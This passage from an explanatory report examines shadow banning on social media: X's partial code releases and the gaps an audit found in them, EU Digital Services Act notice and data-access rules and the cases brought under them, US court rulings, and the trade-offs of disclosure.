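Ibrahim and Girmay also ran 24 defensible versions of their analysis, which differed in the unit, the outcome and the languages included. Nineteen gave a significant result, and the results did not all point the same way. Every version that counted readings was significant, compared with half of those that counted accounts. A researcher could therefore choose reasonable-looking options one at a time and reach a dramatic conclusion without any intention to mislead. The study's five rules, each already standard in statistics, would make that harder:

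1. Analyse the data at the level of the independent unit, and report the design effect and the effective sample size before any pooled test.
2. State what that unit is. For a comparison of accounts, it is the account. If the suspected penalty applies to single posts, use a model that allows for similarities among posts from the same account.
3. Adjust for account size, video age, language and region before blaming a gap on viewpoint.
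4. Register the planned analyses in advance, and publish the results of every reasonable version instead of one favourable result.
5. Report how large an effect the study could have detected and present the finding as a limit on the size of any suppression. Claim that the platform caused a gap only after a randomised experiment on the platform itself.

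## What published code and legal access reveal

The platforms hold the data needed to tell whether they penalized a post or it drew little interest. X has voluntarily published some of the missing information, and European law now requires large platforms to explain some of their decisions and provide access to some of their data.

### X's code releases

When Twitter published its code on March 31, 2023, Elon Musk promised that any interested person could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". He also said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. But the public copy fell far behind. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

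On January 10, 2026, Musk promised new code within seven days and another release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026). X published a rewritten system on January 20. The next major updates came on May 15, more than 16 weeks later, and on August 13.

| Release | What the company added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for gathering, ranking and filtering posts, with the ranking weights in a separate place | The trained models, the data behind them and most of the code for training safety classifiers |
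| September 2025 | 65,319 lines, including code that attaches labels from Grok, xAI's language model, to posts | The weights in use, the models and Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system built around one transformer | The weights and the trained model |
| May 2026 | Software that runs the ranker from start to finish, and code for classifying posts and mixing in advertisements | The full-size model and the weights in use |
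| August 2026 | The weights, the visibility filters and a tool that shows some users their labels | The full-size model, its training data and the instructions for the language models that label posts |

Some details of the May release come from *What changed*, an unsigned guide for marketers, which warns that X's live weights and experiments may differ from the published ones.

The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could now run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the released ranker is a small demonstration model of about three gigabytes, and X says in its documentation that the production model has more layers, without giving a number.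 Anyone can therefore use the released ranker to order posts, but the order may differ from what X's users saw.

The label tool, Under the hood, came out the same day. X offers it only to people who have posted at least ten times in the past month, and each report covers the previous calendar month. If the swimming teacher posts two videos a week, she posts only eight or nine a month and would not qualify. If she did qualify, a label that X attached to her pool video on September 2 would first show up in October, long after the council's meeting.

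### Code without the model

In a statement reproduced in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X said it hoped the August release would let people judge "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". Researchers had already doubted that published code could do this.

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported researchers' objections to the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it to audit X. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but lacked the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted the training data, since a model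 trained on biased data can rank posts in a biased way regardless of the surrounding code. The August release partly addressed Lazzaroni's complaint but did not address Foroughifar's.

Arvind Narayanan made the general argument in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a recommender's training code describes only how a model should learn, while what it learns comes from records of what users did. Two models trained on the same data with different code will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same code.

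Two platforms can run identical code and still rank the same posts differently, so reading the code alone does not show which post will rank higher. Under X's August weights, the hostile post from the earlier example scored 0.19 and the recipe 0.12, because the model predicted a 3% chance that the hostile post would get a reply. If another platform ran the same code but its users rarely answered insults, its model might predict a 1% chance. The hostile post would then score 0.09 and rank below the recipe.

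Narayanan thought three things mattered more than code for studying a feed's effects. The first is configuration, meaning the signals a platform uses and how it defines engagement. X has now published much of this. The second is the trained model, which companies generally can't release because it could expose the private behaviour it learned from. The third is the feedback loop between users and rankings, which researchers can understand only through long studies and experiments. Twitter had just made such work harder by firing its algorithmic transparency team and cutting off most of the data access outside researchers relied on.

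His argument still holds well for ranking. X says it has removed every hand-built feature from its ranker since he wrote, so even more now depends on the model, and Thickstun thinks the company's own engineers can no longer see why it produces many of its results. The argument is weaker for filtering. A rule that drops every post labelled as spam unless the viewer follows its author works the same way whatever data the company holds, so published code is much better evidence of a rule than of a ranking. But the rule depends on the label, which a model usually assigns, and the code is weaker evidence of how the model does that.

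### An audit that started from the feed

Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested how much an auditor can learn from published code. Few researchers had tried this, and a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that involved reading source code, a study of news apps.

The 2025 version of X's code is about 615,000 lines long, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished For You feed. They found the code that assembled the feed and traced each decision in it to the component or data behind it, then to whatever fed that component, and so on. Each trail ended either in something they could read or in a "dead end", where running code depended on something X had not published. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references and checked every claim about the code themselves.

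They also checked whether the current feed still used each piece of code. X's release included three abandoned pipelines from 2023, which referred to 36 settings that seemed to be missing. Some of these settings controlled filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Without checking whether the code still ran, someone could have wrongly reported that X was still hiding links to its rivals.

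They sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A filter that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts |
| III, interface only | That the software asks an outside service for an answer | Grok's labels on each post |
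| IV, opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

Most of what determines a feed fell into the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends. Three directly concern filtering: the instructions and model Grok uses to label posts, the definitions of its labels, and the switches that turn labelling and its filters on or off. The other ten mainly concern ranking and gathering candidates. They include the ranking models, the 30 weights, the list of evergreen posts and the way X assigns its gold and grey badges.

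The pool video shows how the three filtering gaps affect an author. The 2025 code contains four filters, all off by default, that remove posts Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. But nobody outside X can check whether swimsuits count as adult content, how often Grok gets this wrong, or whether X had the adult-content filter switched on.

A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer point to Muse, Meta's AI agent, whose files contained a "safety blocklist" of addresses it could not open, including the websites of *The New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

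One of Grok's labels recorded whether a post leaned left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X used the label only for metrics and it did not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release that used it. This is fair evidence that X's 2025 code did not multiply posts' scores according to their political leaning. However, the software could log how many left- and right-leaning posts each viewer had received, and unreleased services could read the same labels.

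Replacing ordinary classifiers with a language model also makes auditing harder, because a classifier normally gives the same answer each time it runs on the same post, while a language model may not. Even with Grok's instructions and weights, an auditor might get a different label from the one X acted on. X produces each label once and stores it, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

Bekavac and Mayer audited X's 2025 code because they had already begun when X published its new system in January 2026, and X's help pages still pointed to the older code. Their count of 13 therefore does not describe the current feed. X has since published its new ranker's weights, which were missing in 2025, but it still withholds its language models' instructions, the most important gap for filtering. Reading code also can't establish that a company runs what it has published.

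### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes legal duties on platforms, and the heaviest fall on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Four of the DSA's articles are relevant to demotion.

| Article | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give an author specific reasons for removing, demoting or otherwise restricting a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms | Does not cover low reach that comes only from predicted interest |
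| 27 | Set out the main parameters of the recommender in plain language, and why some count more than others | Does not require code or exact weights |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user (very large platforms only) | Safety filters can still remove posts from that feed |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as harm to elections or minors (very large platforms only) | An author who suspects a demotion cannot use it to ask about her own post |

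An Article 17 notice must state what the platform did, the facts it relied on, whether software made the decision, which law or rule the post broke, and how to contest the decision. The act's preamble lists shadow banning among the restrictions covered.

X would have to notify the teacher if it wrongly labelled her video as nudity and hid it from strangers, but not if its ranker had merely predicted that few people cared about council budgets. The law is harder to apply when a platform gives all political posts a lower score, as Facebook did from 2021. The platform can argue that Article 17 does not apply because it has not accused anyone of breaking a rule, and that a line in its Article 27 description is enough. The law therefore gives users the least protection against the kind of limit most likely to amount to topic suppression.

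X's label tool would not satisfy Article 17 on its own, because it gives monthly totals instead of reasons for each decision. Onyx Digital Intelligence concluded that no DSA transparency duty requires a platform to publish its models' instructions, weights or source code, so X did not break the law by withholding them. But Articles 17 and 27 contain no general exception for information that might help people manipulate the system. The same blogger, who writes from South Africa, noted that a user there whose reply X had labelled would have no comparable right to an explanation.

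At least one user has won a case under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had not given Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, the reasons the article requires when it made his account hard to find. X had restricted the account after he posted about an EU proposal against child abuse images. Mekić had to notice the restriction himself and then sue, which few people would do over a few weeks of lost reach.

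The digital rights group Bits of Freedom also took Meta to a Dutch court over Article 38. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but both apps put users back on the profiled feed after they left. In October 2025 a judge ordered Meta to make the choice simpler and to remember it. Meta said it would appeal. Meta has a commercial reason to make a chronological feed hard to keep, because people in the 2020 experiments spent much less time on both apps when they had one.

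### Billions of notices

Platforms must send a copy of each Article 17 notice, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. The database could in principle show how often each platform demotes posts and why. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the eight largest social media platforms changed their moderation around the June 2024 European Parliament elections, using the 1.58 billion notices they filed from March to October that year.

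On six of the eight platforms, the number of notices rose only modestly faster between the June vote and July 18, when the Parliament chose the Commission's president. Tessa and colleagues then compared the date of each post with the date of the decision about it to check whether the platforms had delayed decisions on posts from the election period, and found no wave of late ones.

Either the platforms barely changed their practices, or the database doesn't show the changes. Tessa and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation. On May 10, 2024, for instance, the number of notices from TikTok jumped because it had suspended many accounts, but it described its reasons too generally for anyone to tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

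The numbers are also hard to compare. TikTok filed 646 million notices and X 628,000. Snapchat, whose EU audience is about the size of X's, filed nearly four times as many. X also reported no delay between publication and decision, which is hard to believe because users can report old posts. X may moderate far less than its rivals, or it may count or report its decisions differently.

A more basic problem is that each platform decides which of its actions count as restrictions. If it treats a lower score for political posts as ordinary ranking, it files no notice, and the database has no record of the change. A low number of reported demotions can therefore mean that a platform rarely demotes posts or that it defines restrictions narrowly.

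### Fines and inquiries

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was not transparent enough, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks or demotes posts.

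The finding on researchers' access to data matters most for the study of suppression. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had applied narrow eligibility rules, reviewed applications slowly, set tight quotas and banned scraping (the automated copying of public pages). The Commission decided that a platform may not use prices to restrict research, reject people for their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban eligible researchers from scraping.

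According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed in July to screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers public data free of charge and drop its contractual ban on their scraping. A month earlier, the board of national regulators that advises the Commission had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X has until mid-January 2027, six months, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

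X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, and the Commission responded that it had a solid case and was ready to defend it (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

A separate European Commission inquiry covers X's feed. The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023 and widened the part about recommender systems in January 2026, as *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced. The wider inquiry includes X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission is asking whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its feed, not whether X suppresses anyone, but it can demand internal documents and explanations that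 no outside researcher could get.

At the same time, it opened an inquiry into sexualised images of real people, including children, that X's users had made with Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks what anyone can expect of regulators on more contested content if they cannot enforce the law in a case about child abuse images. Political posts are among the most contested content, and it is much harder to prove that a platform has quietly demoted them.

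*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission, November 2026) concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing similar videos to someone who has watched a few about sadness or body image. The preliminary finding is about excessive repetition of a subject, not suppression.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions get data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers can also get data that the company doesn't publish.

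The fine on X concerned public data, as did the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on October 24, 2025. The Commission preliminarily found that both companies' burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. It also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain themselves or submit evidence when appealing moderation decisions. Companies can reply or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

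Better public data would make audits like Ibrahim and Girmay's cheaper and larger, but it still wouldn't show whether content did poorly because of low interest or a penalty. For that, researchers need the second kind of access, which became available on October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the Irish one, because X, Meta, TikTok and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland. The applicant must work with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the project, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would create serious security problems or expose trade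 secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

The rules give examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, data about recommendations and moderation, and the results of companies' own randomised experiments (A/B tests). This is close to the data needed to explain the pool video's 300 views. Candidate logs would show how many people the ranker evaluated the video for, its predictions would show their estimated interest, and a test with the rule switched off would show how many views the rule had prevented.

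Requests for vetted access under the DSA are new, and they have to be precise to succeed. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer still wrote that such requests would become more common. They list what they could not find out as things to request, such as the settings X used in production, Grok's instructions, its error rates for each label and a sample of stored labels. The DSA does not mention source code, but the vetted-access rule does not exclude it. A request must also serve research on systemic risks, so a researcher could ask whether a platform limits posts about local politics across a country before an election, but not why one teacher's video reached few people.

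Companies' reports on their own risks are another possible source. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission assess whether it could release a risk report by X. The Commission declined, citing a general presumption against disclosure. In February, the Ombudsman closed the case with regret and disagreed that this presumption could apply to such reports.

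### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires a platform to tell people that it has demoted them, explain its ranking or open its data to researchers. Senators have proposed a law on researchers' access since 2021, but Congress has not passed one. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked people to describe their experiences of shadow banning, but this did not require platforms to explain anything.

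Florida and Texas tried to regulate moderation directly in 2021. The Texas law barred the largest platforms from limiting posts because of their viewpoint, and it counted "de-boosting" a post, or denying it equal visibility, as censorship. Florida's law restricted the shadow banning of posts by or about political candidates. Both laws also required platforms to explain individual decisions to affected users.

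The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also gave guidance on feeds such as Facebook's. She wrote that when a platform removes or demotes posts under its own content rules, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. A state may not override those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

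The majority left open how far the Constitution protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards of its own. A company has a strong constitutional claim when it deliberately demotes posts it finds offensive, but may have a weaker one when it simply maximises engagement. Feeds do both, so courts will have to decide which part of the software a law affects.

The Court did not decide whether a state can require explanations. It told the lower courts to ask whether the duty would unduly burden a platform's expression, given the number of decisions involved. YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. The European database offers some evidence about that burden, since eight platforms filed 1.58 billion notices in eight months. The notices were vague, which suggests that a duty to notify is easier to meet than a duty to explain.

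Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it also covers recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 2023, and in August 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so the law did not protect TikTok from a suit over a ten-year-old girl's death. Bekavac and Mayer argue that evidence from code matters here because it can show whether a harm came from users' posts or from a choice the platform made, such as boosting paying accounts.

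### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Companies give three main reasons for limiting disclosure, and each applies to some kinds of information much more than to others.

The risk of gaming is greatest for the instructions that X's language models follow to detect spam. A spammer who had them could run a similar model, test a thousand versions of a message and post only those that passed. Ranking weights are less risky to disclose, because a user who knows that a reply counts ten times as much as a like still has to get people to reply. Disclosing them does invite some manipulation, and Engadget found users posting advice on going viral as soon as the January code appeared. X excluded the weights from that release "for security reasons" but published them seven months later, so it cannot have considered the risk overwhelming. Narayanan argued that gaming is no objection to transparency in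 principle, because companies can detect it and make their systems more resistant.

Trained models and viewing records can reveal a person's politics or health, so privacy is a strong reason not to publish them. It is a weak reason to refuse access to vetted researchers who work under security rules, and it does not justify refusing to show an author the labels on her own posts.

Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding information to judge from outside, because only the company knows what a rival could do with it. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's release gives outsiders no way to assess whether secrecy justifies a particular omission. X has shown that a company can publish its ranking weights without letting competitors copy its feed, since they would still lack the model and its training data.

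Publishing the result of a randomised test of a demotion rule raises few of these concerns. If a platform reported that views of the affected posts rose by, say, 40% with the rule switched off, that number would not identify any user, give spammers a threshold to stay under, or help a rival copy the ranker. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether the platform had reported the result honestly.
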